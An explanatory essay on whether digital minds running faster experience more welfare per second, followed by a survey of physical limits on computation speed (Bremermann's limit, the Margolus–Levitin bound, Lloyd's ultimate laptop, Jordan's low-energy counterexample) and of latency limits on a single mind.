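# The Subjective Speed of Digital Minds and the Physical Limits on Experience per Second

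## What does it mean to say that a digital mind runs faster?

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer. The example most writers on the subject use is an *emulation*, a program that reproduces the workings of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe one way to make an emulation. Technicians preserve a brain, cut it into thin slices and scan the slices under microscopes. They combine the resulting map of neurons and connections with a theory of what each type of neuron does, and run the combined model on a powerful computer. The technology is hypothetical, but if it existed, people could move an emulation to a faster machine, which nobody can do with a brain.

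Suppose an emulation runs a thousand times faster than the brain it came from. In one day it does about 2.7 years' worth of thinking. If it watches the outside world through a camera, the world will seem almost still. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine someone dropping a coffee mug, which the emulation watches sink towards the floor while it finishes the morning newspaper and sends a few emails. This is roughly right, since a mug takes about 0.4 seconds to fall from a table, long enough for the emulation to do six or seven minutes of thinking at a human pace.

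So far this describes only how much *thinking* happens in a day. Many writers go further and hold that the emulation has also had 2.7 years of experience, and that if it spent the day in pain, it suffered 2.7 years' worth. Whether they are right matters a great deal. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, for instance, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) count speed among the reasons digital minds might get far more well-being from the same resources than humans can.

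This discussion of speed assumes that a digital mind can be conscious. That assumption is controversial, but if it is false, a faster computer would have no experience to speed up.

### The speed factor

The *speed factor* of a mind, written s, is its speed divided by the speed of a reference run of the same mind. If the reference run takes an hour to work through a crossword and a faster run does the same processing in 3.6 seconds, the faster run has s = 1,000. For emulations, the reference is usually the speed of the original human brain. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Hanson (2016) calls an emulation an "em" and one with s = 1,000 a "kilo-em". He expects this to be the typical speed in an economy of emulations. The factor can also be less than 1. Hanson's "milli-em" runs at a thousandth of human speed, so it does about 86 seconds of human-speed thinking per day.

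Running faster is different from being cleverer. The fast run has the same thoughts in the same order and makes the same mistakes in the crossword. It is also different from running more copies. A thousand copies at human speed do as much thinking per day in total as one kilo-em, but none of them gets through more than a day of it. (Both might produce more experience, which is why it's easy to run them together.)

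There are two complications. First, a mind goes through exactly the same processing at a higher speed only if its inputs speed up too, as they would in a virtual world running on the same computer. The emulation watching the mug gets far less new information per thought than a human onlooker does, so it will think different things. Second, s compares a mind with itself, and an AI system that wasn't copied from a brain has no human-speed original. We can say that it runs twice as fast as it did on last year's hardware, but how its pace compares with a human's is a separate and much less clear question.

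### Objective, felt and judged duration

The *objective duration* of an experience is how long it lasts by an ideal clock travelling with the subject. The clock has to travel with the subject because, under relativity, observers who move relative to one another can disagree about how much time separates two events. As Mogensen explains in *Welfare and Felt Duration*, a pain still has an objective duration, because the time that a clock records along its own path, which physicists call *proper time*, is the same for all observers.

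Suppose an emulation with a day-long headache is on a ship travelling at 60% of the speed of light. Seen from Earth, the ship's clock runs slow by a factor of √(1 − v²/c²), which is 0.8 at this speed, so it advances eight hours while clocks on Earth advance ten. People on Earth and on the ship can disagree about how long this part of the voyage took, but not about what the ship's clock showed at the start and end of it. They can therefore agree on the headache's objective duration over this part of the voyage, which is the eight hours measured by the sufferer's own clock.

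Travel doesn't change the speed factor either. The computer sits next to the clock, and from Earth both seem to slow down together, so a kilo-em on the ship still does 8,000 hours of thinking in those eight hours. In *The Subjective Experience of Time*, a report for the research group Rethink Priorities, Schukraft (2020) similarly writes that moving an animal at close to the speed of light changes which events are simultaneous for it but not its experience of time.

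*Felt duration* is how long an experience is for the one who has it. Many writers call it subjective duration or subjective time. *Judged duration* is how long someone believes or estimates that something lasted. People often confuse the two. Mogensen describes a person who is in pain for six minutes but believes before, during and forever after that it never lasted more than five. She is no better off for the mistake. In a similar case from Schukraft, someone with short-term memory loss stubs her toe, and the pain is just as bad even though she won't remember it.

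An emulation's estimate of how much time has passed could easily be no guide to how long that time felt. If the emulation can see a clock in the outside world, it knows that only one day has passed. If it lives in a virtual world whose calendar keeps pace with its thinking, it will say that almost three years have passed.

A higher rate of felt time is also different from a feeling of speed. As Mogensen points out, time presumably seems to pass neither quickly nor slowly to any mind perceiving the world in its normal way, whether the mind belongs to a human, a hummingbird or an emulation on fast hardware. Everyday comparisons are therefore a bit misleading. Time drags on a dull afternoon, but, as Schukraft observes, other people don't appear to move in slow motion and a favourite song keeps its tempo. Bostrom and Yudkowsky think much the same about stimulant drugs, which probably leave the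 basic speed of the neurons about the same and make the brain switch between thoughts more often, with less subjective time on each. In an emulation with s = 1,000, by contrast, every process speeds up together, and a song on the radio would become a series of very long, very low groans.

Philosophers disagree about what felt duration is, and none of this explains it. Lee (2013), in *Subjective Duration*, denies that a stretch of experience has any built-in felt length, and thinks the closest thing to it is how long the experience seems in retrospect to have lasted.

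### Intensity times duration

A *valenced experience* is one that feels good or bad, such as a toothache or the relief when it stops. *Welfare* is how well or badly a life, or part of it, goes for the one living it. Hedonists think welfare consists only of valenced experience. Other theories add satisfied desires, or goods like knowledge and friendship. Schukraft notes that every plausible theory gives experience at least some role. The question about speed therefore arises under all of them, though under non-hedonist theories it concerns only part of welfare.

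How much does a single experience add? The simplest answer is:

welfare from an experience = intensity × duration

with pleasures counting as positive and pains as negative. If the intensity varies, one takes the intensity at each moment and adds it up over the whole episode (mathematically, an integral over time). Lee mentions that psychologists and economists have measured "experienced utility" in this way. The idea itself is much older. Vacchablogga's *Experiencing time, and pain* (2020), a blog post on this question, traces it to Jeremy Bentham, who made the value of a pleasure or pain depend on its intensity and its duration, among other things, and didn't specify *which* duration.

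Bentham had little reason to specify whether the duration in his formula for the value of a pleasure or pain was felt or objective, because human brains all run at about the same speed. Bostrom and Yudkowsky suggest that this is also why familiar moral norms don't settle which duration counts. For a kilo-em, an emulated mind that runs 1,000 times faster than a human brain, the two durations differ by a factor of 1,000. We can call the view that the formula should use felt duration the *felt-time view*, and the view that it should use objective duration the *clock-time view*.

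For example, a pain might have a constant intensity of 4 on some scale. The amounts in the table below are intensity times seconds, assuming that felt duration rises in proportion to speed and that speeding up doesn't change intensity. Both assumptions could be wrong.

| Run | Objective duration | Felt duration | Amount of pain, felt-time view | Amount of pain, clock-time view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
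| Human speed | 6 seconds | 6 seconds | 24 | 24 |
| 1,000 times human speed | 6 seconds | 100 minutes | 24,000 | 24 |
| Human speed | 100 minutes | 100 minutes | 24,000 | 24,000 |

When both minds run for six seconds, the fast one suffers a thousand times more on the felt-time view, while the two suffer equally on the clock-time view. But the fast mind's six seconds can consist of exactly the same computational steps as 100 minutes of the slow mind. For those two runs, the felt-time view implies equal suffering, while the clock-time view implies that the slow run contains a thousand times more pain. Each view therefore has a consequence that some people find hard to accept.

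Lee offers a gentler version of the choice. You must go through one of two sessions of pain, each an hour long by the clock and equally intense at every moment. Just before one of them, someone will double the speed of all the processing in your brain, so that the hour will be subjectively like two. Lee thinks the commonsense choice is the session without the speedup. He shares that intuition, although he thinks it relies on experiences having a built-in felt length, which his own theory denies.

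### The claim and its three links

With these terms in place, the claim that a mind running a thousand times faster has a thousand times more pleasure or pain per hour breaks into three parts. Writing t for objective duration:

- The speed link: a digital mind can run at a speed factor s far above 1.
- The experience link: felt duration rises in proportion to speed, so that felt duration = s × t.
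- The welfare link: welfare rises in proportion to felt duration, so that welfare = intensity × felt duration.

Put together, they give welfare = intensity × s × t.

Bostrom and Shulman (2023) state the link between speed and experience most plainly, writing in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that "Subjective time is proportional to speed of computation". They add that running the same computation in half the time generates the same quantity and quality of experience. In a list of the ways in which one can have more or less conscious experience, they give duration as "wall-clock time × speed of computation", where wall-clock time is time measured by an ordinary clock. They list the number of copies separately. They put these propositions forward "very tentatively" and mostly without supporting argument.

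The usual reference for the link between subjective speed and welfare is Bostrom and Yudkowsky's Principle of Subjective Rate of Time. It holds that when the duration of an experience has basic moral significance, "it is the experience's subjective duration that counts". Before stating the principle, they ask whether, if a fast AI and a human are both in pain and you can only help one of them first, the AI's case is more urgent because it goes through more subjective pain for every second of delay. With a speed factor of 1,000, a one-minute delay would mean a minute of pain for the human and more than 16 hours for the AI.

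The other question is about punishment. A kilo-em sentenced to four years in prison will serve 4,000 subjective years if the court means calendar years, but will be out in about 35 hours if it means subjective years.

The prison case shows why the principle needs its opening condition. A prison sentence is partly meant to keep an offender away from the public, and for that purpose the 35 hours that pass for the public are what count, however long the sentence was for the prisoner. Lee similarly remarks that a pain that lasts longer by the clock can be worse simply because it takes up more of a busy day. The principle doesn't cover these considerations. It concerns only how much the experience itself matters, which in the prison case would be the hardship of the sentence.

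Bostrom and Yudkowsky acknowledge that they state the principle without arguing for it, which seems to be common. *The Subject in Subjective Time*, a thesis posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that writers who notice the distinction tend to just declare that subjective time is what matters. The nearest thing to a defence it mentions is Schukraft's, which starts from the idea that we already measure a pain's intensity by how it feels. Mogensen, by contrast, argues that no available account of felt duration makes it plausible that felt duration matters in itself.

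The three links can fail separately. If physics or engineering capped the speed factor at 20, no digital mind could have more than 20 times the human rate of pleasure or pain by this route, even if the other two links held. The experience link could be partly right, because felt duration might rise with speed but not in proportion to it. If it rose only as the square root of speed, a kilo-em would live through about 32 days of experience per day rather than 1,000. If the welfare link is false, an emulation could live through 2.7 years of agony in one day, and the agony would still add only a day's worth to the total.

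## What is the fastest rate at which matter can compute?

A digital mind can't run faster than the computer underneath it, so a limit on how fast matter can compute would also limit the speed factor. Physicists have looked for such a limit without needing to know what future computers will look like, by working out how many distinct steps per second the energy in a lump of matter could drive. The best-known answer is about 5 × 10^50 steps per second for one kilogram. The theorem behind this number is solid, but deriving a limit on computers from it takes an extra assumption, and a counterexample from 2017 shows that the assumption can fail.

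The per-kilogram figures below are for *throughput*, the total number of operations a computer performs per second across all its parts. A single mind might be able to use only a small fraction of that.

### Bremermann's limit

In 1962 the mathematician Hans-Joachim Bremermann conjectured that no machine or organism can process more than 2 × 10^47 bits per second per gram of its mass. The unrounded figure, now called *Bremermann's limit*, is about 1.36 × 10^47 bits per second per gram, or 1.36 × 10^50 per kilogram.

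The number comes from two famous formulas. Einstein's E = mc² gives the total energy in a mass m. Planck's E = hf links an energy to a frequency f, where h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10^−34 joule-seconds. Setting the two energies equal gives

f = mc²/h

For one kilogram, this is 9 × 10^16 joules divided by 6.63 × 10^−34 joule-seconds, or 1.36 × 10^50 per second.

But this is a frequency, and it isn't obvious why it should also be a number of bits per second. Bremermann reasoned that a machine has to store its information physically, and he supposed that it uses energy levels. To read a level, the machine has to measure energy to within some accuracy ΔE. It can store the most bits by dividing its energy, mc², into packets of size ΔE, each either present or absent, which gives mc²/ΔE bits. He took the energy–time uncertainty relation, ΔE × Δt ≥ h, to mean that a measurement lasting Δt can't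 be more accurate than h/Δt. So the machine can read at most mc²Δt/h bits in a time Δt, which is mc²/h bits per second. The argument doesn't depend on how the machine works, or on whether it works serially or in parallel.

The weak point in Bremermann's argument is its use of the uncertainty relation. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Lloyd mentions the criticism that Bremermann misread the relation, and calls it a fallacy that measuring energy to an accuracy ΔE has to take a time Δt. The physicists Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm had already refuted that idea. On the correct reading, the relation concerns how quickly a system can change, regardless of how long anyone spends measuring it. Lloyd also reports the criticism that Bremermann ignored degeneracy, meaning that several states can share the same energy, so counting energy levels doesn't count states.

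Bremermann offered the limit only as a conjecture. A later approach, based on a sounder argument, gives a figure just four times as large.

### Energy spread and the time a state takes to change

The sounder approach is to ask how long a physical system needs to change from one state to another that is clearly distinct from it. In quantum mechanics, two states can partly overlap, in which case no single measurement can always tell which one a system is in. When the overlap is zero, a measurement can distinguish them with certainty, and physicists call the states *orthogonal*. When a bit flips from 0 to 1, it must reach an orthogonal state for the next step of the program to use the result reliably, so moving to an orthogonal state is a natural candidate for the smallest step of a computation.

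Leonid Mandelstam and Igor Tamm found the first bound of this kind in 1945. A quantum system usually has no single definite energy. Measurements on many identically prepared copies would give a range of values, with an average E and a standard deviation ΔE, called here the energy spread. A system with no energy spread never changes in any measurable way, and Mandelstam and Tamm worked out how much spread a change requires.

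Deffner and Campbell (2017), in *Quantum speed limits*, a review of the field, go through the derivation. Let p be the probability that a measurement would find the system still in its starting state. The general uncertainty principle limits how fast p can change:

|dp/dt| ≤ (2ΔE/ħ) × √(p(1 − p))

Here ħ is h divided by 2π. Now write p as cos²θ, so that θ is the angle by which the state has turned away from its starting point. The inequality simplifies, and θ can't grow faster than ΔE/ħ. An orthogonal state is a quarter-turn away, at θ = π/2, so the time to get there is at least

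πħ/2ΔE = h/4ΔE

The Mandelstam–Tamm bound doesn't by itself limit the speed of a system with a fixed average energy, because the spread in energy can be enormous even when the average is small. Suppose a system has a one-in-a-million chance of having a million times the energy E, and otherwise has none. Its average energy is E, but its spread is about 1,000 times E. The bound would let this system reach an orthogonal state in a thousandth of the time h/4E. The system never reaches one, because 99.9999% of the probability stays in the lowest level and the state hardly moves. The bound is correct here but too weak to be useful, so a limit in terms of average energy needs a separate proof.

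### Deriving the Margolus–Levitin bound

Margolus and Levitin gave that proof in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998). They consider an isolated system and set its lowest energy level to zero.

1. Write the starting state as a superposition of states with definite energies E₀ = 0, E₁, E₂ and so on. Let pₙ be the probability of finding energy Eₙ. The probabilities add up to 1, and the average energy is E = Σ pₙEₙ.

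2. As time passes, the probabilities stay fixed and each component only rotates in phase, at a rate that depends on its energy. The overlap between the starting state and the state at time t is therefore

   S(t) = Σ pₙ e^(−iEₙt/ħ)

3. This is a complex number. Its real part is Σ pₙ cos(Eₙt/ħ) and its imaginary part is −Σ pₙ sin(Eₙt/ħ). The system has reached an orthogonal state when S = 0, which requires both parts to be zero.

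4. For every x ≥ 0,

   cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x)

   The two sides are equal only at x = 0 and x = π.

5. Put x = Eₙt/ħ, multiply by pₙ and add up over all the levels. The 1s add up to 1, the x terms to Et/ħ, and the sines to minus the imaginary part of S. So

   Re S ≥ 1 − 2Et/πħ + (2/π) Im S

6. At the moment when S = 0, this becomes 0 ≥ 1 − 2Et/πħ. Rearranging,

   t ≥ πħ/2E = h/4E

The proof depends mainly on the inequality in step 4. The average of the cosines could depend on every detail of the energy levels, but the inequality bounds it using only the average of x and a sine term. The average of x depends only on E, and the sine term vanishes at the moment of interest. A small chance of a huge energy therefore no longer helps, because it matters only through its effect on the average.

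For a system with one joule of energy above its lowest level, h/4E is about 1.7 × 10^−34 seconds.

### Why some papers print h/2E

An equal superposition of states with energies 0 and 2E, which has average energy E, reaches the bound exactly. After a time h/4E, the second component has rotated by half a turn relative to the first, and the superposition is orthogonal to its starting state. After another h/4E, it is back at the start.

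A machine that only flips back and forth between two states isn't computing very much, however. Margolus and Levitin therefore also ask how fast a system can run through a long sequence of states, each orthogonal to all the others. For a cycle of N such states at a steady pace, they find that each step takes at least

((N − 1)/N) × h/2E

With N = 2 this is h/4E again. With N = 3 it is h/3E, and for long cycles it approaches h/2E, because a longer cycle has to use more energy levels equally. If the whole cycle takes a time T, the levels must be whole multiples of h/T, and N orthogonal states require equal weight on at least N of them. The lowest-energy choice is 0, 1, 2 and so on up to N − 1 units of h/T, with an average of (N − 1)/2 units.

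A system with average energy E can flip between two states 4E/h times per second, but in a long cycle it can visit only about 2E/h new states per second. Margolus and Levitin show that ordinary large systems can in principle sustain this slower rate through long sequences of very nearly orthogonal states. They use the slower rate to conclude that an extra joule can never raise a computer's rate by more than about 3 × 10^33 operations per second. Some later papers state the theorem in general with a minimum time of h/2E, which is correct for each step of a long cycle but twice the true minimum for a single flip.

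Splitting the energy between separate parts doesn't change the maximum total rate of computation. If ten parts each have a tenth of the energy, each can compute a tenth as fast, so their rates add up to the same figure.

### Can anything reach the bound?

The average energy and the spread each set a minimum time, and the longer of the two is the limit. *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics* (Levitin and Toffoli, 2009) showed that this combined bound can't be improved. Only the equal superposition of two levels described above, whose spread equals its average energy, reaches the bound exactly. For any other ratio of spread to average, some states come arbitrarily close to the bound, but none reach it.

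Mathematicians have also proved a version of the Margolus–Levitin bound for a state that changes only partway, so that it still overlaps its starting state. A 2003 paper proposed this version but relied on an equality checked only numerically, to seven digits. Proofs came much later, including one by Andrzejewski, Bolonek-Lasoń and Kosiński (2023) that uses only elementary calculus, in *Note on the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit for arbitrary fidelity*. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) then identifies every system with finitely many levels that changes by a given amount in the shortest time the bound allows.

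The partial version is useful in the laboratory. Ness, Lam and colleagues (2021), in *Observing crossover between quantum speed limits*, tested both bounds on single atoms in a trap made of laser light. A pulse as short as 45 nanoseconds put the atom into a superposition of two internal states. In one state, the centre of the trap was suddenly shifted, so the atom started to slide downhill. In the other, the atom stayed where it was, providing a record of the starting state. A second pulse made the two versions interfere. The strength of the interference showed how much the sliding version still overlapped with its starting state, and the pattern's early changes gave the average energy and the energy spread. The team averaged over about 20 atoms at a time to collect data faster.

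Ness and colleagues tried 34 combinations of settings, and the overlap never fell faster than the two bounds allow. In most runs the Mandelstam–Tamm bound was the tighter one throughout. In a few, where the atom had received only a small push, the Margolus–Levitin bound became tighter after a while. These atoms stayed far from an orthogonal state, so the experiment tested the bound for partial changes of state, not for a complete flip. *Quantum highway* (2024) describes a later experiment that looked for minimum as well as maximum speeds, in systems that included a superposition of six quantum bits.

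These results are not very surprising, because the bounds follow from basic quantum mechanics. The experiments also test only how fast states change, which may differ from how fast a computer can compute.

### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

Lloyd applied the theorem to what he calls the "ultimate laptop", a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. He supposes that the laptop can put all of its energy into flipping bits, including the energy that normally sits in the mass of its particles. That is 8.9874 × 10^16 joules. Each flip takes at least h/4E, so the most the laptop can do is

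4mc²/h = 5.4258 × 10^50 operations per second

The maximum of 5.4 × 10^50 flips per second is four times Bremermann's figure, because a flip can take as little as h/4E, while Bremermann's argument would allow one bit per h/E. The total doesn't depend on the machine's design. A single logic gate with all the energy would flip at this maximum rate, and a million gates sharing the energy equally would each flip a millionth as often.

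The number of bits the laptop can hold depends on how many distinct states it can be in, which its maximum entropy measures. An exact calculation would require a complete theory of particles and gravity, which nobody has, so Lloyd estimates the entropy by treating the laptop as a litre of light with the energy of a kilogram of matter. This light would have a temperature of 5.87 × 10^8 kelvin and could hold 2.13 × 10^31 bits. The estimate isn't very sensitive to the simplification, since allowing for 10,000 times as many kinds of particle would raise the entropy only tenfold. If the laptop used all its memory, each bit would flip about 10^19 times per second.

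So the laptop at full power would look like a small piece of the Big Bang. Lloyd acknowledges that "packaging issues alone" make it unlikely that a computer could reach the memory limit.

Heat is a more serious problem than packaging, although in principle a computer doesn't have to produce any. Rolf Landauer showed in the 1960s that only operations that erase information have to release heat, and Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be done without erasing information. But every real machine makes errors, and to correct an error it has to get rid of the wrong bit. Lloyd supposes that the laptop radiates these bits from its surface. At 5.87 × 10^8 kelvin, the surface can carry them off only if fewer than about one operation in ten billion goes wrong. Even then, 4.04 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun's output, would have to flow through a machine the size of a milk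 carton, replacing all of its energy in less than a nanosecond. Lloyd concludes that a real machine would have to run more slowly than the limit allows.

More recent work suggests that the same problem is permanent. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, point out that if each step has a fixed chance of error, however small, the blank memory needed for error correction grows in proportion to the length of the computation. A better machine can reduce the memory needed per step, but not to zero.

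Ordinary matter, with its atoms intact, would compute far more slowly. A kilogram contains around 10^25 atomic nuclei. Lloyd supposes that each nucleus stores one bit and that electromagnetic forces between nuclei and electrons perform about 10^15 operations per bit per second. This gives around 10^40 operations per second. The figure is a rough estimate, not a proven limit, but it is more useful than 5 × 10^50 for thinking about computers made of ordinary matter.

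| One kilogram of matter | Operations per second | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Bremermann's limit | 1.36 × 10^50 (in bits) | mc²/h |
| Long sequences of orthogonal states | 2.7 × 10^50 | 2mc²/h |
| Lloyd's ultimate laptop | 5.4 × 10^50 | 4mc²/h |
| Lloyd's estimate for ordinary matter | about 10^40 | 10^25 bits, each switching 10^15 times per second |

Today's machines are far from any of these limits. Nearly all of their energy stays in the mass of their atoms and does no computing, and they use huge numbers of electrons to hold each bit. Reilly and Lloyd estimate that a modern transistor uses about 10^−16 joules per operation. If all of that energy went into a perfect flip, the flip would take about 2 × 10^−18 seconds. Real transistors take roughly a picosecond, several hundred thousand times longer.

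A quantum computer looks far better than this if one counts only part of its energy. A nuclear spin in a magnetic field can flip in exactly the minimum time if E is only the energy of the interaction between the spin and the field. Reilly and Lloyd say the same about quantum computers in general, with E as the energy of the interactions that carry out the logic gates. Such a machine runs at the limit set by its interaction energy, but it is still very slow for its mass because that energy is a tiny part of mc².

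Adding more mass raises the limit, but too much mass would make the computer collapse into a black hole. Ng (2008), in *Spacetime foam*, combines this constraint with the Margolus–Levitin bound to show that a sphere of radius l can perform at most 2(l/l_P)²/π operations in the time light takes to cross it, where l_P is the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10^−35 metres. For a radius of one metre, this is about 2.4 × 10^69 operations in 6.7 nanoseconds. Reaching that limit would require more than a hundred times the mass of the Earth inside the sphere.

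### A computer that evades the theorem

Writers, including Ng, usually describe the Margolus–Levitin theorem as a cap on how fast any computer can perform operations. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of alien technology, still lists it and Bremermann's limit as limits on the rate of information processing.

But the theorem limits how often a system can reach a new orthogonal state. To get a limit on computing, one must also assume that a computation of G operations takes the machine through roughly G orthogonal states. This assumption seems safe, because in an ordinary computer every logic gate that changes a bit produces an orthogonal state, and in a quantum computer a typical gate comes close to doing so. Timing also seems to support the assumption. A machine with a small energy spread can't do anything at a sharply defined moment, so one might expect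 its operations to get out of order if they came too close together.

In *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, Jordan (2017) found a way around both points. His machine performs G gates while passing through only about three orthogonal states, no matter how large G is.

The design builds on an idea of Richard Feynman's, which can be pictured as a bead on a wire with a row of marks, one for each gate. When the bead moves from mark 499 to mark 500, gate 500 acts on the data. If the bead moves back, it undoes that action. The bead represents a counter made of quantum bits. The laws of quantum mechanics make the count move along the marks much as a free particle moves along a line, without any push from outside.

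If the bead sat at exactly one mark at a time, every move would take the machine to a new orthogonal state and the usual limit would apply. But a quantum particle can spread into a wavepacket that covers many positions. Jordan makes the wavepacket about as wide as the whole computation, so it covers roughly G marks. When a packet that wide moves by one mark, it still overlaps almost completely with its previous position, so the machine's state hardly changes even though a gate has acted.

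A packet that covers G marks seems to have done part of the computation before it starts, and at the end it would still cover marks where the work is unfinished. Jordan deals with this by adding G marks at the beginning and G at the end whose gates do nothing. The packet starts out covering only the idle marks at the beginning, so the data are untouched. It then moves across the G marks with real gates and finishes on the idle marks at the end, where every part of the packet is paired with the completed result. The machine passes through three mutually orthogonal states, with the packet at the beginning, in the middle and at the end, and changes gradually from each to the next.

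The gates also act in order, because the bead can reach mark 500 only through mark 499. The time at which any particular gate acts is extremely uncertain, but the uncertainties are correlated.

A real packet also spreads out as it travels, so Jordan works through an example that leaves more room, with 2G idle marks on each side and a packet that starts with a width of G/4. A measurement at the end of the run has at least an 88% chance of finding the completed result. He also shows how to lay out the machine on a flat surface so that each part interacts only with its neighbours, and no interaction involves more than four quantum bits.

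A wide, slow packet has very little energy and very little energy spread. Jordan gives two designs, the original and a variant in which the packet keeps its shape as it moves. The table shows how speed relates to energy in each design as the computation gets longer, if the strength of the individual interactions stays the same.

| As the number of gates G grows | Original design | Variant with a rigid packet |
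|---|---|---|
| Time for the whole run | grows as G² | grows as G |
| Gates per second | falls as 1/G | stays constant |
| Energy spread | falls as 1/G² | falls as 1/G |
| Average energy above the lowest level | falls as 1/G² | doesn't become small |
| Gates per second divided by energy spread | grows as G | grows as G |

In the original design, gates per second divided by average energy also grows as G. This ratio has no maximum, so a machine's energy does not cap its speed. The theorem still holds, because the machine takes at least h/4E to reach each orthogonal state, but it does a lot of computing in that time.

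However, Jordan's machine doesn't beat Lloyd's laptop. With interactions of fixed strength, the original design gets slower as the computation gets longer, and it compares well with Lloyd's limit only because its energy falls even faster. That energy is also only the machine's working energy. In the simplest version, every mark on the wire needs its own quantum bit, and if each bit is an atom or anything else with mass, the total energy mc² grows with G. Jordan can shrink the counter by using interactions that involve more bits at once, but he can't eliminate it. So nobody has described a kilogram of matter that performs more than 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, although there is no longer a proof that energy alone rules it out.

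### What else would have to be true for a limit to hold?

Jordan doesn't think the universe allows unlimited computing speed. But he thinks deriving a limit requires assumptions about physics beyond a fixed amount of energy, and he discusses several such assumptions.

A maximum strength for interactions might restore the limit on speed. Multiplying every interaction in the original design by G² would make the machine faster as G increased, without changing its average energy, but for this design to reach unlimited speed, its interactions would have to grow without limit. It is an open question whether another design could reach unlimited speed while its energy, energy spread and interaction strength all stayed bounded. If none can, adding a cap on interaction strength to the caps on energy and energy spread would be enough to limit speed.

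Another route uses signal speed and density together. If signals travel no faster than v, and a cubic metre holds at most ρ quantum bits, then neighbouring bits are about ρ^(−1/3) apart and a gate between them takes at least

ρ^(−1/3)/v

A signal moving at the speed of light takes about 7 × 10^−19 seconds to travel the 0.2 nanometres between neighbouring atoms. If each atom holds one bit and can operate on it once in that time, the limit for a kilogram of 10^25 atoms is roughly 10^43 operations per second. This limit is looser than Lloyd's 10^40 for ordinary matter, but it doesn't depend on the link between energy and orthogonal states, so Jordan's construction can't get around it.

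Matter much denser than atoms would need a different limit on density. Jordan notes that, in simple cases, a simulation of colliding particles with total energy E needs to resolve space only down to about ħc/E, which suggests that experiments at that energy can't use bits packed more closely than that. With this spacing and signals travelling at the speed of light, the formula gives a minimum gate time of about ħ/E. This is the same order of magnitude as the Margolus–Levitin time, so a similar limit may apply to gates performed in sequence, though it would rest on an argument about fields and space. At the most extreme densities, gravity limits how many bits fit into a region, but Jordan warns that it may be unclear which bits count as neighbours, and the formula might not apply.

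Noise could matter more than any of this, because real machines are imperfect and their surroundings disturb them. A computation that runs on almost no energy, with its progress spread over billions of steps, seems very fragile. Jordan says he knows of no one who has established whether error correction could protect it. If it can't, nobody could build such a machine, though the construction would still be a valid mathematical counterexample.

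### Newer results

*Thermodynamic Limits of Quantum Search* (2026) supports Jordan's central point with a different argument. It examines a kind of quantum computer that searches a list by changing its state slowly and smoothly from a neutral starting point to the answer. The machine moves to a nearly orthogonal state just once during the whole search, so the quantum speed limits give no strict bound on this kind of search, however long the list is.

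Reilly and Lloyd still use the theorem as a cap, stating that a system with energy E can perform at most 4Et/h operations in a time t, and they don't mention Jordan's counterexample. Their argument treats an operation as something that can flip a bit, which is fine for one flip in isolation. Jordan's machine is a problem for the next step, multiplying the time for a single flip by the number of operations.

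The most substantial new bound, from *Quantum Frequential Computing* (Woods, 2024), concerns power, defined here as the energy a computer starts with divided by the time it runs. Woods treats the computer as a clock. If its data go through a definite sequence of distinct states, someone who looked at the data partway through could work out how much time had passed. Quantum mechanics limits how precisely any system can serve as a clock, so it also limits how quickly the distinct states can follow one another.

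For a fixed running time, the number of gates per second can grow at most in proportion to the power. Reaching that rate of growth requires the part of the machine that controls the gates to be in a *squeezed* state, which has less uncertainty in one quantity and more in another. Without squeezing, speed grows only as the square root of the power, so a hundred times the power gives ten times the speed. Woods illustrates the square root with a sliding puck that triggers a gate each time it moves its own length. Doubling the gate rate means doubling the puck's speed, which takes four times the energy. He also proves that general-purpose computers can in theory come arbitrarily close to both rates of growth.

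Woods's and Jordan's results are compatible because Woods's bound assumes that the data pass through a sequence of orthogonal states, which Jordan's design avoids. Halfway through a run, Jordan's data register holds many stages of the computation at once, so reading it would give only a rough idea of the time.

A digital mind on conventional hardware would be on Woods's side of this divide. Conventional computers write their intermediate results into memory cells that are definitely 0 or 1, so each step that changes a bit puts them in a new orthogonal state, and the Margolus–Levitin cap applies. A mind on Jordan's kind of machine would also have trouble interacting with the outside world. If it looked through a camera or said something partway through the run, this would presumably leave a record of how far the computation had got. The record would narrow the wavepacket, which would remove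 the advantage of keeping it wide.

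## How fast could a single mind run?

Even a computer with the throughput of Lloyd's laptop, 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, might not run one mind very fast. Many of a mind's steps need the results of earlier steps. For example, a person solving a crossword has to think of a word before checking whether it fits. The mind can therefore use only part of the computer's throughput at any moment.

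The time that one step takes, including the time for signals to travel between parts, is its *latency*. Suppose a computer runs an emulation at human speed, and its owner buys 999 more computers like it. Throughput goes up a thousandfold, so the owner can run a thousand emulations. But the original emulation gets faster only if the extra computers shorten its steps. They may manage this for a while by dividing up the work inside each step. Eventually, though, travelling signals take up most of the step, and more hardware doesn't make them arrive any sooner. So latency sets the speed of a mind, while throughput sets how many minds can run. (Whether many slow minds are worth as much as one fast mind is a separate question.)

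Much of a brain's work can be done in parallel. In *Scales*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, Hanson notes that a neuron usually takes at least 20 milliseconds to react. If someone recognises a face in half a second, the longest chain of neurons reacting one after another can have only about 25 links, though billions of other neurons may be active at the same time. An emulation therefore doesn't have to run many steps per second, though each step takes a huge amount of computation.

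How far a computer can speed up those steps depends on how quickly its parts can exchange results. Lloyd's laptop exchanges them slowly compared with how fast it computes. It is about 10 centimetres across, so light takes a third of a nanosecond to cross it, and each bit can flip about 10^10 times in that period. A step that needs data from the far side has to wait at least that long, though each region can do a vast amount of work on its own data in the meantime.

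Lloyd suggests compressing the machine, or concentrating its energy in a few gates, for mostly serial computations. Compression shortens the distances signals travel. But he finds that the machine stays at least somewhat parallel until it collapses into a black hole. At that point, flipping a bit takes about as long as sending a signal around to the other side, and the computation becomes entirely serial.

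### How small does a fast mind have to be?

A signal in the brain takes roughly 15 milliseconds to travel 15 centimetres, about the length of the brain. Light covers the same distance in 0.5 nanoseconds, 3 × 10^7 times faster. If an emulation's hardware had the size and layout of a brain, its speed factor couldn't exceed 3 × 10^7, because signals from one end to the other would arrive too late.

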